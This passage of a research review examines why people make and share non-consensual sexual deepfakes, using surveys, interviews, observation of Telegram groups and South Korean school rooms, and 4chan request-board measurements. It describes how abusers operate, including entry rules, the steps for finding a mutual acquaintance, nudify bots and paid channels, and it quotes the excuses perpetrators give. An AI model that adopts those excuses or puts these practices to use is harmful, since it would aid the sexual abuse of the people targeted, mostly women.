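The targets are similar too. In the survey by Powell and colleagues, 30% of those who had shared an image said their most recent target was their current partner, 22% a former partner and 20% a friend. A survey of 3,044 Americans by Ruvalcaba and Eaton, which Powell and colleagues cite, found that 5.1% had shared such images. About two thirds of the images were of a current or former partner.

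Partners are still the most common targets of sexual deepfakes, even though a fake needs only an ordinary photograph and could be made of a classmate, colleague or stranger. Abuse with real images tends to target partners because they send nudes or undress in front of the perpetrator. That deepfakes also target them most often suggests that many people use the technology as a new way to pursue an existing conflict. This pattern fits theories from research on relationship violence better than theories about strangers on forums.

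Parton and Rogers (2025), in *The predictors, motivations and characteristics of image-based sexual abuse*, note that image-based sexual abuse rarely has a single motive, which makes it awkward to write laws that depend on a particular intent. For example, a man may share a fake of his former girlfriend both out of anger and to make his friends laugh.

### Joke as a reason and as an excuse

People who say they shared a deepfake "for fun" or "as a joke" may have wanted to make friends laugh or enjoyed doing something forbidden, or they may simply be telling the researchers that it wasn't serious. The last is a neutralisation, close to what Sykes and Matza called denial of injury, and it reveals little about what the sharer wanted at the time.

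One option in the Spanish questionnaire shows how easily motives are confused with beliefs that make people less reluctant to act. Among the reasons for making such content, respondents could choose that people see it as less serious than using real images. That belief may remove a reason not to make a fake, but it doesn't explain why anyone would want to make one.

There is some evidence that excuses contribute to image-based abuse. Powell and colleagues measured how far people played down the harm of such abuse or excused those who commit it, using a seven-point scale. Each extra point was associated with 36% higher odds of having committed it, after allowing for other characteristics. But they measured attitudes after the abuse, and people who have done something harmful have a reason to decide that it was harmless. To find out whether the excuse came first, researchers would have to question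 the same people before and after they commit abuse.

A follow-up question about the audience would also help. Someone who sent a fake to three friends and hoped the target would never find out probably wanted a laugh, while someone who sent it to the target's employer did not. Interviewers can explore this in more depth than a tick-box survey allows.

### Hidden acts and false confessions

Surveys about abuse are prone to under-reporting because respondents know that others disapprove, and some would be admitting to a crime. Volunteers may also differ from people who don't take part. Powell and colleagues' survey company invited 64,241 people, and 9.5% responded.

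Comparing reports from perpetrators and targets is one way to check whether perpetrators under-report what they have done. In the ten-country sample, 14.5% of people said that someone had threatened to share an intimate image of them, three times the 4.8% who admitted making such a threat. Some of that gap may be due to concealment, although one person can threaten many others. The figures for deepfakes are much closer, with 2.2% reporting that they had been targets and 1.8% that they had been perpetrators. Many targets never learn that a fake exists, which lowers the 2.2% figure, so the smaller gap doesn't show that people are more honest about deepfakes.

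False reports of committing abuse can also distort the results. Some people click through online surveys without reading, and others give shocking answers for amusement. These answers matter more when few respondents report abuse. If 1% of respondents falsely said they had committed it, they would make up almost a third of a 3.2% total. In the ten-country survey, YouGov screened out bots and people who answered too quickly, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

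Such answers would affect the reported motives too, because someone who ticks boxes at random is as likely to choose money as a joke. They could also exaggerate how often the same people commit several forms of abuse. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2022) found such overlap in *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse*, and in the survey by Powell and colleagues, 7.8% of respondents said they had taken or made images, shared them and threatened to share them. Many of these people may well be persistent abusers, but the figure would also include anyone who answered yes to everything.

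### Why so many targets are men

Surprisingly, sharers in the three-country survey reported fakes of men (56%) more often than fakes of women (41%). Powell and colleagues found a nearly even split for intimate images in general, with 46% of sharers naming a man as their most recent target and 47% a woman. Men in the ten-country survey were also more likely than women to say that someone had made a deepfake of them (1.6% compared with 0.7%). Yet almost all the person-specific models and nudify sites in the studies by Hawkins, Gibson and their colleagues were for making images of women.

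These studies differ partly because they count different things. Someone who has made 500 fakes of women counts once in a survey but could account for 500 images on a forum. Studies of websites also miss fakes that never appear in public. Umbach and colleagues suggest that this may apply to sexual extortion, in which the perpetrator demands something in return for not releasing an image. Some research finds that sexual extortion is more common among male targets. Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* describes a pattern of abuse against men for money, humour and humiliation, while women were often targeted to harm, control or sexualise them.

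Jokes between male friends could account for many more. A man who puts a friend's face on a naked body and posts it in their group chat has shared a sexual deepfake without permission, even if the friend laughs too. This would fit how often people give "joke" as a reason, and it would mean that the survey category includes acts that differ greatly in seriousness. Researchers could test the idea by breaking down motives by the target's gender and relationship to the sharer, although with so few sharers some of the groups would be tiny.

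Careless answers may also have inflated the share of male targets. If people tick at random, about half of the targets they report will be men, which pulls any survey towards an even split. Random answers alone would not produce a male majority, but with perhaps 150 sharers, 56% is not reliably different from half. The surveys give good reason to think that forums and nudify sites understate how often men are targets, but they are much weaker evidence that men are targets as often as women.

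## Interviews with perpetrators and with people they targeted

Some of the men counted as targets in surveys are probably victims of their friends' jokes. An Australian man whom researchers call Luca made fake images and videos of his male friends in sexual acts with other men. He made some for stag parties and had some printed on T-shirts. In a survey, he would count as someone who shared them "as a joke", but he also told interviewers that he liked being the centre of attention and felt pressure to perform for his friends.

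### Who took part and where the images went

Luca was one of 10 perpetrators whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed in June 2024, along with 15 targets. A recruitment company invited people on its database, and 33 said they qualified. The 25 who took part spoke by audio call for an average of 48 minutes and received a small payment. Men interviewed men where possible, because male perpetrators had told male interviewers more in the team's earlier research. The perpetrators were eight men and two women aged 22 to 53, and the targets were 11 women and four men.

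All 10 perpetrators had made and shared sexual deepfakes, and one had also threatened to share them. Nine targets said someone had made a fake of them, and eight said someone had shared one. Eight had received threats to make a fake, and seven had received threats to share one.

Perpetrators mostly sent the images by private message to the target, to the target's friends or family, or to their own friends. Some used social media or dating apps. Targets also found fakes on pornography sites, and one found a subscription account that someone had opened in her name and filled with images of her face on another woman's body. Researchers who monitor public forums would have missed most of the private messages.

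Flynn and colleagues argue that because all 10 had shared their fakes, they must have wanted more than to satisfy their curiosity. But the way people joined the study could also explain why they had all shared. An estimated 56% of makers in the Spanish survey also shared. If the same were true of Australians, there would be only about a 0.3% chance (0.56¹⁰) that 10 randomly chosen makers would all be sharers. The study therefore probably missed people who make fakes without sharing them, perhaps because they don't think they have done anything researchers would call abuse.

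### Four motives

Only targets mentioned **money** as a motive. Four described extortion by people they had met online. Lincoln refused when a stranger on a video call tried to get him to undress. The stranger then took a shirtless photograph from his social media page, turned it into a fake nude and demanded money. Lincoln refused to pay, and "they did end up sending that photo to a friend of mine". Zainab received similar threats after a friendly call with no sexual content. Extortion with real images requires the target to send a nude or undress on camera, so refusing is some protection, but Lincoln and Zainab were threatened without having done either.

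The perpetrators' silence about money is weak evidence that people rarely share for money. If one sharer in five did it for money, as in the three-country survey that Hedrih describes, a random group of 10 sharers would have about an 11% chance of including nobody with that motive. The interviews may also have missed professional extortionists, who are unlikely to sign up with a market research company.

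Only perpetrators mentioned curiosity as a motive. "You just want to see what's possible," said Nova, who described getting a buzz from being able to create such a thing. It was most common among perpetrators over 35, who had grown up without these tools. Curiosity explains making a fake much better than it explains sharing one, and few perpetrators gave it as their only motive.

**Causing harm.** Perpetrators set out to hurt someone only after a break-up or other conflict with a partner, or after the target had rejected them. Eugene's boyfriend had cheated on him and left. Eugene opened profiles in the man's name on three dating apps and put fakes in their private folders. "I just wanted a little bit of revenge," he said. Jesse sent fakes of a former partner to chat groups at their workplace and to a group that included her adult daughter. This humiliated her, and he also enjoyed the attention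 he got from the same audience. A survey that recorded only his main reason would have missed the other one.

**Peer reinforcement.** Louis shared both real nudes and fakes with male friends. A real nude was "a trophy" that proved he had slept with the woman. His friends admired a fake for its workmanship, and "They say, 'wow, that's awesome'." This supports the idea that a fake brings a man little sexual capital, but it complicates the prediction that praise for skill will disappear once the tools are easy to use. The tools were already easy in 2024, when Luca could search for a website and put a picture in. Louis's friends asked him how he had made the fake, so they may have admired him because they had never tried it themselves, and that kind of praise should fade as more people use the tools.

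### Male and female targets

The individual cases only loosely fit the pattern in Monash University's summary, which linked money and humour to male targets and control to female ones. Eugene took revenge on a man, and Zainab, a woman, faced extortion. The relationship between the two people seems to predict the motive at least as well as the target's gender does. Revenge followed break-ups and rejections, the extortionists were people the target had met only online, and the jokes were about friends and classmates.

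Ideas about gender still shaped the jokes about men. Idris made fakes of a friend whom others were already teasing for "acting a bit gay", and Luca's fakes also relied on the idea that sex between men is embarrassing. Flynn and colleagues suggest that men may join in to avoid being targeted, and may deny being hurt if they are. A target who laughs along may therefore not have found it funny.

These findings are consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which describes non-consensual intimate imagery as overwhelmingly targeting women and girls. Interviews with a few volunteers can show that men make fakes of their friends and how the joke works, but not how common the practice is.

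### How perpetrators excused themselves

Most perpetrators could describe a harmful sexual deepfake, but thought their own were different. Asher Flynn, who led the research, calls this a "clear disconnect" in Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers*. Idris thought a fake was harmful if someone made it look real to damage a reputation, and harmless if it was "clearly done as a joke". Malik accepted that a fake might compromise other people, but said of his own, "It was quite funny." Others said the software had made it easy. Jesse called his images "art", which is closer to what Bandura described as putting a harmful act into harmless language than to an appeal to higher loyalties, the category Flynn and colleagues chose. Jesse didn't claim to have acted for anyone else's sake.

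Surveys have been unable to settle whether such excuses come before or after the act, but Deon's account offers some evidence. Up to 20 members of his online group edited and circulated pictures of another member's former girlfriend, taken from her subscription account. When a couple of members raised concerns, the others decided that she was "fair game" because she had put the pictures online herself. If Deon remembers this correctly, the group used the excuse at the time to answer an objection, and he didn't invent it later for the interviewer. Members who had doubts could then rely on it too.

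Some targets also played down what had happened. Emilia called it "a very stupid joke that went too far", and others compared themselves with people who had suffered physical violence. Three targets tried to report the abuse to the police, who took no action and told one of them to "just delete the photo". None of the 10 perpetrators had received any legal penalty, so they rarely had to defend their excuses to anyone in authority.

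### Which motives are older than the technology

*Understanding the attitudes and motivations of adults who engage in image-based abuse* (Mortreux, Kellard and colleagues, 2019) provides a comparison from before nudify tools were widespread, and the cases it describes involve real images. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, commissioned the research. Between August 2018 and January 2019, the team interviewed 12 frontline workers, including police officers, defence lawyers, psychologists and people who run courses for violent men. They also interviewed 16 adults as perpetrators, but recruitment was so difficult that the 16 included two who said others had accused them and one who had only thought about committing this abuse.

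| Motive | 2018–19, real images | 2024, fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Revenge and control | Mostly described by frontline workers | Described by perpetrators and targets |
| Status | Proof of sexual success | Praise for skill or humour |
| Amusement | Showing friends pictures from partners or dating apps | Fakes of male friends |
| Money | One case of extortion | Four cases, all described by targets |
| Curiosity about the technology | Not among the motives listed | Described only by perpetrators |

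Curiosity about what the software can do is the only motive that looks new. The others are older, but people act on them differently with fakes. One lawyer told Mortreux and colleagues about a man who photographed a woman naked after sex and sent the picture to friends with the comment "You can't any longer say that I'm gay". A fake could not have proved that he had slept with her. Idris, whose friends were also preoccupied with who was gay, used fakes to direct the suspicion at somebody else.

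The excuses have changed in a similar way. In 2019 perpetrators often said the target had agreed to the picture or sent it herself. One man, who had sent a friend a sexual video of his wife, was comfortable because he had shown it to one person instead of millions. Someone who fakes a nude from an ordinary photograph can't say the target agreed to a nude, and is more likely to argue nobody would mistake it for real.

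Mortreux and colleagues interviewed frontline workers and perpetrators, who described the problem very differently. Frontline workers thought abuse by partners and former partners was most common, and linked it to stalking and violence. Few perpetrators described anything like that. Most talked about showing friends a picture from a dating app or passing round images of people they knew. Police and lawyers mainly see reported cases, whereas perpetrators who volunteer for interviews may do so because they think what they did was minor. People may have volunteered for the 2024 interviews for the same reason, so we can't use the number of jokers among them to estimate how many sharers are joking.

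### Closeness and status in ordinary friendships

Luca had also forwarded real nudes to be accepted as "one of the boys", and he described the fakes as "just another avenue" for getting attention. In O'Rourke and Haslop's focus groups and follow-up interviews, participants describe such friendships from the inside, although the images they discussed were real.

One young man said that he and his friends could post anything personal in their private chat and "we'd be there for each other". Another swapped nudes of former girlfriends with other men. He compared this to trading cards and called it "a proper connection". A large collection also gave a man status. One participant called a fellow student with more than a thousand pictures "the ultimate lad". But friends mocked men who boasted too much about sex.

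Some participants had misgivings. One recalled that when friends at college looked at nudes of girls in their class, "everyone knew it was wrong", but having others there made it comfortable. Another belonged to a work chat full of women's nudes and didn't object because the members were colleagues and some were his friends. A man who speaks up in such a chat may lose his standing and possibly the people he turns to when he has a bad day. That helps to explain how a group can keep sharing images that several of its members dislike.

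Some men in their mid-twenties said that their friends had stopped sharing nudes as they settled down with girlfriends. They did not always show the same respect to women they saw casually.

A research synthesis of 68 studies, summarised by Culture Reframed, also found that people share intimate images without consent mainly as a form of homosocial bonding, so the finding doesn't rest only on a few dozen people who agreed to be interviewed.

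### People who make fictional material

Many people make sexual images with AI without depicting anyone real. For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 makers of AI sexual content, most of whom they found through an online community with rules against sexual deepfakes. Participants' reasons included unusual sexual tastes, artistic expression, money and the technical challenge. They also valued the company, and one liked showing pictures to strangers in the community because friends would find the hobby "a bit weird". People can evidently want an audience for sexual images without wanting to degrade anyone.

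Three of the 28 interviewees said in their interviews that they had made sexual deepfakes, which none had mentioned in the screening questionnaire. One was bored with pornography, noticed that nobody had published an add-on model of a particular celebrity, and made and posted one. Another accepted payment to train an add-on model on photographs of a stranger and never asked what the client did with it. The third, whose job is to test AI systems for weaknesses, claimed to post deepfakes to warn people that the models were unsafe. But the posts contained little or no information beyond the model's name, and the researchers reported the posts to the platform.

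None of the three said they wanted to hurt anyone, and their motives overlapped with those of participants who made only fictional images. The two groups differed in what they refused to make. Two other participants had turned down paid requests for fakes of real people. One of them, a developer, said that users requested an undressing feature more than any other and that he would not build it. Someone who wants a technical challenge or praise from other hobbyists could get either from pictures of an invented person, so a community with firm rules might be able to redirect them, but such pictures would be no use to Eugene or Luca.

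Sexual gratification is not among the four motives in the Australian interviews, but participants in the study by Mink and colleagues discussed it freely. One said a friend made sexual cartoon images of people he knew because he couldn't be with them in real life. The difference may arise because Mink and colleagues invited people to talk about sexual content, whereas Flynn and colleagues invited them to talk about abuse. In an interview about abuse, people may find it harder to admit to arousal than to a joke. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studied what people wrote to each other online, found evidence of both sexual gratification and a wish to humiliate women publicly.

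### When targets and perpetrators disagree

Perpetrators who had acted in anger talked about how badly the other person had treated them, while targets in similar situations talked about power. Stella's former partner shared fakes of her as she was leaving him, which she saw as part of his earlier abuse: "It was about control." Neither Eugene nor Jesse described what he had done as abuse of a partner. Louis insisted that he and his friends "weren't, you know, anti-women". Ashanti, whose male classmate had made fakes of her, called his motive misogynist and thought he also wanted to make his friends laugh.

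Nothing suggests that any of the 10 perpetrators abused any of the 15 targets, so researchers can't compare two accounts of the same event. Perpetrators know what they felt at the time but have reasons to make it sound better. Targets can describe how the person had treated them before, but they have to guess what he was thinking, and some, like Emilia, interpret his behavior charitably.

A perpetrator's choice of audience can help to establish his motive without relying on anyone's description of it. Louis showed his fakes to friends whose praise he wanted. Jesse posted his in a group that included the woman's daughter, and admitted that he knew how much harm it might do.

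## Observation of private chat groups

Researchers know about Louis's friends and Jesse's chat groups only because Louis and Jesse described them. A few researchers and journalists have joined such groups without announcing themselves, to read what members wrote to each other. Most of them studied Telegram, a messaging app whose groups can hold 200,000 people. Telegram also has channels, where only an administrator posts. Its bots are automated accounts that can admit new members, run an archive or turn a photograph into a fake nude.

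### Three studies, and how much of the material was fake

Between January and March 2019, before image generators became cheap, two researchers at Italian universities secretly joined 50 Telegram groups and channels that shared intimate images without consent. They then closely studied three large groups and one bot. They concluded that members were bonding with other men by denigrating women, rather than taking revenge on former partners. Members sometimes shared deepfakes, which the researchers did not analyse.

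Henry and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Doing gender*, although they observed websites rather than chat groups. They add that the rituals of objectifying women on these sites make image abuse seem normal and encourage other gendered violence. That last claim is hard to establish by observation, because the sites may attract men who already approve of such violence. The study concerns non-consensual images in general, so it is only indirect evidence about fakes.

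The largest of the three studies is *Harassment As Infrastructure* by AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology platforms. One of the two researchers from the 2019 study led it, so the two studies are not fully independent. Her team collected 2,788,751 messages from eight Italian and eight Spanish groups and channels between 22 December 2025 and 10 February 2026. Only 19,102 were Spanish, so the overall totals mostly describe Italy.

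For ethical reasons, the team never downloaded any pictures. It recorded only a digital fingerprint of each file, which shows when two files are identical but not whether an image is fake. The best available clue to whether images were fake is what members wrote. The word "deepfake" appeared in 170 messages and the Italian and Spanish verbs for undressing someone in 777, together at most one message in about 2,900. "Bot" appeared in 16,232 messages, but members also used bots for hacking and for finding people's addresses. By comparison, the word "ex" appeared in 106,013 messages.

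Members can share a fake without saying it is fake, so these counts can't show what proportion of the images were synthetic. They do suggest that fakes were one of several kinds of material in the groups, and that the groups would probably exist without them.

### Contribution as a condition of membership

In the large Italian groups of 2019, often the only rule was that members had to send pictures of girlfriends, former girlfriends, friends or acquaintances. Three groups expelled the researchers for posting nothing. Some of the smaller Italian groups in the AI Forensics study had a similar rule. One told newcomers to send a photograph of an Italian girl, which would then go into a public channel.

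Most of the Spanish groups banned members from exchanging material in private messages. Administrators threatened to expel members who did so or who contributed nothing. In several groups with 800 to 1,000 members, AI Forensics saw dozens of abusive images an hour. In the large Italian groups, by contrast, members advertised what they had and then moved to private chats, and the word "private" appeared 21,045 times. The researchers suspect that scandals and prosecutions had made Italian users more careful.

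The Spanish rule against private exchange suggests that some members preferred to share images privately, since administrators would otherwise have had little reason to ban it. The rule is therefore weak evidence that members post for praise, which needs an audience. Requiring members to contribute also keeps the group supplied with new images, which would soon run out if everyone looked and nobody posted.

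When members must contribute to see everyone else's pictures, posting is weak evidence of a wish to belong, because a man who doesn't care about the other members' opinion still has a reason to post. In the earlier model of the choice to share, this rule adds to P, payment in money or images.

A member who needs to meet a quota also doesn't have to post anyone he knows. He can forward a stranger's picture from another group or make a fake. AI Forensics found that 72% of the media in the Spanish groups also appeared in the Italian ones, although only two users had posted in both countries' groups. Members were evidently recycling a lot of material.

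Entry rules may also protect the group by discouraging members from going to the police, since anyone who has posted an image could be reported in return. This would work best where the law covers the image and the other members could identify the person who posted it. Neither condition is certain on an app where people use pseudonyms.

### How members treat targets and each other

In 2019, members of the Italian groups classified women by body type, age and home town, and asked each other for names, phone numbers and social media accounts. They congratulated contributors in military language, calling collecting images a mission and one contributor a soldier. Seven years later, a user in the AI Forensics study thanked another for contributing and called him a genius. Rasmussen and Søndergaard, who combined online observation with fieldwork at a Danish vocational school, describe young men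 sharing, trading and evaluating images to prove their masculinity.

Some practices require another person, unlike viewing an image. Members posted pictures of a girlfriend, friend or cousin and asked other men to masturbate to them. In what they called roleplay, one man pretended to be a particular woman and sent her pictures to another during a sexual chat. The pictures were often synthetic or altered, and some users added fake audio. The word "roleplay" appeared in 43,066 messages. These practices are some of the best evidence that people share for sexual gratification, a motive that hardly came up in Flynn and colleagues' interviews with perpetrators.

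It is harder to tell how often members want to hurt the target. Anne Craanen, a researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), emphasises the boasting and celebration among men, and in ISD's *Telegram channels a key part of nonconsensual imagery ecosystem* (2026) says they are "trying to punish women or silence women". That motive fits the users who asked others to send a woman obscene pictures and report her reaction. It fits less well with the members who shared pictures of women asleep, or with the many targets who, according to AI Forensics, seemed unaware that the groups existed. Members who hope the woman will never find out may still enjoy degrading her, but they are doing it for the other men.

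In these studies, users hardly ever object openly on moral grounds. In 2019 some warned that sharing was illegal. Others replied that a woman who sends someone a picture has agreed to whatever he does with it, or that consent didn't matter because of the kind of woman she was. When users worried that Telegram would close a group, someone pointed out that they could open it again. Users mostly worried about their own safety.

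The theory of homosocial bonding predicts that all-male groups punish members who object. So far, observers have mainly seen them punish people for not contributing. The AI Forensics team also recorded homophobic replies to men who seemed interested in other men, which suggests that members enforced heterosexuality more openly than loyalty. Members who disliked the images may have left without comment, but nobody has counted them.

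### South Korea's school and acquaintance rooms

In August 2024 the journalist Ko Narin reported in the South Korean newspaper Hankyoreh that people in dozens of Telegram groups were turning photographs of women they knew into sexual deepfakes. The BBC's *Inside the deepfake porn crisis engulfing Korean schools* (2024) describes rooms for particular universities, high schools and middle schools. One, for pupils at a single school, had more than 2,000 members. If members made many fakes of the same student, a separate room might be dedicated to her. One room required more than four photographs of a person, along with her name, her age and the area where she lived.

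Asia Economy's *Over 200 Middle and High Schools... Deepfake 'Gyeopjijinbang' Shock Spreads* explains how rooms for mutual acquaintances worked:

1. A member posted a woman's personal details in the room for his region, to find out whether anyone else knew her.
2. When another member said he did, they made fakes from photographs on her social media accounts.
3. Members exchanged the results, which then spread to so-called humiliation rooms.

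Ten regional rooms had 8,397 members between them. With the nationwide and university rooms, the total came to about 20,000, though some people probably belonged to several.

It is hard to explain why members first look for someone else who knows the woman if they only want pictures. Truthdig's *Inside South Korea's Thriving Digital Sex Abuse Machine* (2026) cites Hankyoreh's report of a channel with around 227,000 participants where anyone could upload a photograph and get a fake within seconds. A man using it did not need to find a mutual acquaintance. An acquaintance might have had better photographs, including some from a private account, but a nudify tool needs only one. The more likely attraction is that a fake of someone both men know gives them something to share that a picture of a stranger does not.

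Rooms could be large even when few people made the images. Asia Economy's *15 Arrested for Distributing Synthetic Nude Photos of University Alumni* reports that police accused 15 people over a room that targeted 17 women from one university. They allegedly made sexual material 90 times and distributed it about 270 times. The man accused of running the room, a 24-year-old graduate student, had reportedly attended the same university as the women.

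### Who the police caught

Most suspects in South Korean deepfake cases were teenagers. Asia Economy's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* gives figures for January to November 2024, including 94 suspects aged 10 to 13. The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025) and Jung Min-ho's *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) give figures for the following year.

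| Period | Offences | Number | Teenagers among suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2024 | Sexual deepfakes | 573 suspects | 80.8% |
| November 2024–October 2025 | Sexual deepfakes | 1,553 cases | Nearly 62% |
| November 2024–October 2025 | All online sexual offences | 3,557 suspects | 47.6% |

These percentages describe the people police identified, and the rooms' members may have been older. A pupil who shares a fake of a classmate is easier to trace than an anonymous adult, because the photograph and the school's name leave few possible suspects. The law also made cases with young targets easier to prosecute. A lawyer told Asia Economy in August 2024 that making a fake of an adult was hard to punish without proof that the maker intended to distribute it, whereas fakes of minors probably counted as child sexual exploitation material. If most of those who target schoolchildren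 are other schoolchildren, this legal difference would have raised the share of teenagers among the early suspects.

Publicity affected the number of cases too. Police received an average of 1.85 reports a day before they announced a crackdown in late August 2024, and 6.98 a day afterwards. The annual total rose from 156 cases in 2021 to 1,202 in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *WS #70 Combating Sexual Deepfakes Safeguarding Teens Globally*. Some of that increase must come from targets who came forward because the police had started to take reports seriously. One student told the BBC that police had earlier discouraged a target at her university from pursuing her case because "the photos were fake".

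Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, said that many young people seemed to treat deepfakes as "entertainment to share among friends". Suspects have a reason to play down their conduct to police, but a counsellor who treats young sex offenders also told the BBC that teenagers saw deepfakes as a game or a prank, and "joke" was among the most common reasons sharers gave in surveys. Adults share deepfakes too. Jung Da-hyun (2026) reports in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* that investigators arrested a serving Seoul officer in September 2026. They accuse him of making more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew and distributing deepfakes through Telegram.

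### What the South Korean state did

OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024) reports that in September 2024 police began investigating whether Telegram had aided and abetted the offences. Telegram said it had been removing content reported from South Korea. Later that month, parliament made it a crime to watch or possess a sexual deepfake, according to ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*. This extended the law to group members who watched without posting.

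Police then ran a year-long crackdown on all online sexual offences and took 221 people into custody, The Korea Herald reports. They also asked the internet regulator to delete or block 36,135 items, according to Asia Economy. From June 2025, a revised law allowed police to investigate undercover when the target was an adult, according to ZUM's *police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*.

Foreign companies made enforcement harder. Jung Min-ho reports that police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and received answers to 58%. The regulator said overseas sites rarely removed material when it asked, so it had internet providers block access within the country. The evidence on laws and site closures addresses whether sharing declined as a result.

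### Communities or businesses?

Some groups and channels exist at least partly to make money. AI Forensics found sellers offering permanent access to channels and archives for €20 to €50, or subscriptions from €5 a month. Some advertised recordings of rape and of child sexual abuse. Other users sold hacking services or recruited people to promote a nudify bot in return for 40% of the revenue. Two Italian groups and one Spanish channel invited people only after they had subscribed to unrelated channels, on subjects such as financial trading. Franco, Gaggi and Palazzi (2024) note in *Characterizing Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse on Telegram Groups and Channels* that some administrators demand proof of payment before they let anyone in.

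Bot operators can also give users a reason to share. In *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, Jarvis, an investigator at the Centre for Information Resilience, describes bots that offer free credits to newcomers, daily bonuses, and more credits for recruiting others. Several bots or linked services display users' fakes in galleries or rank them, and some reward popular posts. Someone who would have kept an image to himself might publish it there to pay for the next one. Jarvis reviewed menus, adverts and payment pages, but did not measure how many users respond to these rewards.

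Swapping was nonetheless far more visible than selling. "I exchange" appeared in 243,758 messages in the AI Forensics data and "I sell" in 1,483, a ratio of about 164 to 1. That ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because Italian users posted the same offers repeatedly, while a seller who uses a channel needs to post a price only once. Two accounts wrote about 40% of the 2,011 messages that mentioned archives.

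People who swap pictures in a private chat may be strangers who want only the pictures, so swapping doesn't prove friendship. *Shame, shaming and economy* draws on interviews with nine Danish perpetrators aged 15 to 25 and a year of observation on the dark web. It distinguishes sharing among acquaintances from sharing in an organised, anonymous environment. The same person can take part in both, for example by buying a picture from a stranger and showing it to his friends.

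Whether selling replaces the wish to belong seems to depend on who can post. In a channel, subscribers see what the administrator provides but can't post to impress each other. Two of the Spanish channels had 21,537 and 11,430 members and resembled shops more than clubs. Asia Economy's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* describes a similar case in South Korea, where police arrested two people for selling deepfakes through a channel and booked 24 of their customers.

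Sellers in groups rely on members for pictures of classmates, colleagues and girlfriends that an outsider could not easily get. An administrator who makes everyone contribute gets new pictures to sell without paying for them. Sellers in groups therefore probably profit from men's wish to take part, although none of these studies traced an archive back to the members who contributed to it. If they do, a payment ban should shrink channels more than groups.

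### What observers miss

Researchers find groups through searches and invitation links, so they are most likely to find those that advertise. Because sellers advertise more than friends do, these studies probably make the practice look more commercial than it is. The 2019 researchers came across small groups, generally of no more than 20 people, that targeted particular girls and resembled ordinary chats between friends. Such groups don't need to publish a link. The AI Forensics team also chose only groups where members were actively exchanging images, and found larger Spanish groups after it had stopped collecting data.

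The 12 groups in that study, excluding channels, had about 91,000 memberships, and roughly 57% of these were silent for the seven weeks. Some silent members may have handed over a photograph to get in. Others may be curious or disgusted, and some may be police officers. Even for members who posted, the researchers had to infer age and sex from usernames and passing remarks.

Members' messages are also an uncertain guide to their motives. According to Truthdig, a man had to supply a woman's photograph, age, occupation and address, and invent a degrading sexual story about her, to enter some of the South Korean rooms. An observer who later read the story might think he hated the woman, when he may have written it because the administrator required it.

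## Measurements of anonymous request boards

A man in a Telegram group may post a picture because the administrator would otherwise expel him. Anyone can read and post on 4chan, one of the largest anonymous message boards, without registering, so nobody has to share a sexual deepfake to gain or keep access. Two research teams have counted what people share there.

Cui and colleagues collected 80,366 posts from the archived threads of one adult board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. Their software identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes, a third of them videos. They counted every video as a sexual deepfake because over 98% of the 200 they checked were sexual and made with AI. Medeiros and colleagues followed one long-running thread on a general board from June to November 2025. Users opened a new copy of the thread whenever it reached 4chan's limit on posts. The researchers analysed the text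 of 282,154 comments from 813 copies and did not look at the pictures.

In late November the users of that thread moved to 4chan's adult board, where Cui and colleagues began collecting data two months later. The two studies probably include some of the same people.

### Whom people ask for

Cui and colleagues identified 16,876 requests, and about 75% were for people who are not celebrities. Medeiros and colleagues found almost the reverse: 6,098 comments asked for a celebrity and only 190 for a private individual. The thread they studied was built around celebrities, and its guides led to add-on models of 141 famous women and no men. Their method also missed some private targets. If someone posts a colleague's photograph with the word "please", a reader can't tell from the text who she is. Cui and colleagues counted such posts as requests and checked the face.

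The "not a celebrity" category includes more than people the requester knows. Cui and colleagues used an AI model to recognise famous faces. They counted as ordinary anyone the model failed to recognise and any influencer with fewer than 10,000 followers. The classifier was right on 88 of 100 test images. The researchers conclude that requesters mostly target their own social circles. That is plausible, since some providers accept only "IRLs", board slang for people from real life, but the 75% counted as ordinary must also include strangers whose photographs the requester found online.

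Celebrities made up 25% of the requests but 44% of the fakes, so people who post fakes without being asked probably choose celebrities more often than requesters do. Research on sites where makers decide what to publish will therefore tend to understate how often people want fakes of someone who isn't famous.

### Why the two studies disagree about answers

Cui and colleagues report that 22.6% of requests received an answer, while Medeiros and colleagues report 0.4% (62 of 17,702) for picture requests. Most of this difference probably comes from what each team counted as an answer. Cui and colleagues counted a request as answered if any fake in the same thread showed the same face or, when the request had no picture, the same named person. Medeiros and colleagues required a reply that linked back to the request and contained a picture or a resource, such as a model or guide. The table applies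 both rules to four invented cases.

| What happens | Face matching | Linked replies |
|---|---|---|
| A provider posts the fake as a linked reply | Answered | Answered |
| A provider posts the fake in the thread without a link | Answered | Unanswered |
| Someone posts a fake of the same actress for an unrelated reason | Answered | Unanswered |
| A provider sends the fake privately | Unanswered | Unanswered |

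The 0.4% figure is almost certainly too low. Medeiros and colleagues' software labelled 3,625 comments as responses to requests of some kind, but they found only 983 requests for pictures or resources that had a linked reply meeting their definition. Some of those responses may have been refusals or advice, but many providers evidently don't link their replies to the request.

Face matching can also overcount answers, mainly for celebrities, because several people may post the same celebrity in one thread for separate reasons. If someone posts an unknown woman's photograph and a fake of her then appears in the thread, the fake is much more likely to be an answer. The rate for people who weren't celebrities was 21.7%, so the best available estimate is that about one in five such requests gets a public answer. Repeated requests for the same woman could inflate this figure, because one fake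 would count as an answer to all of them.

Neither team could see private deliveries, which would raise the true rate. In *High risk, small platforms*, Oehmig (2026) counted 735 references to four messaging services in 7,616 English-language 4chan posts, so some users were clearly continuing the exchange elsewhere.

### How providers run their threads

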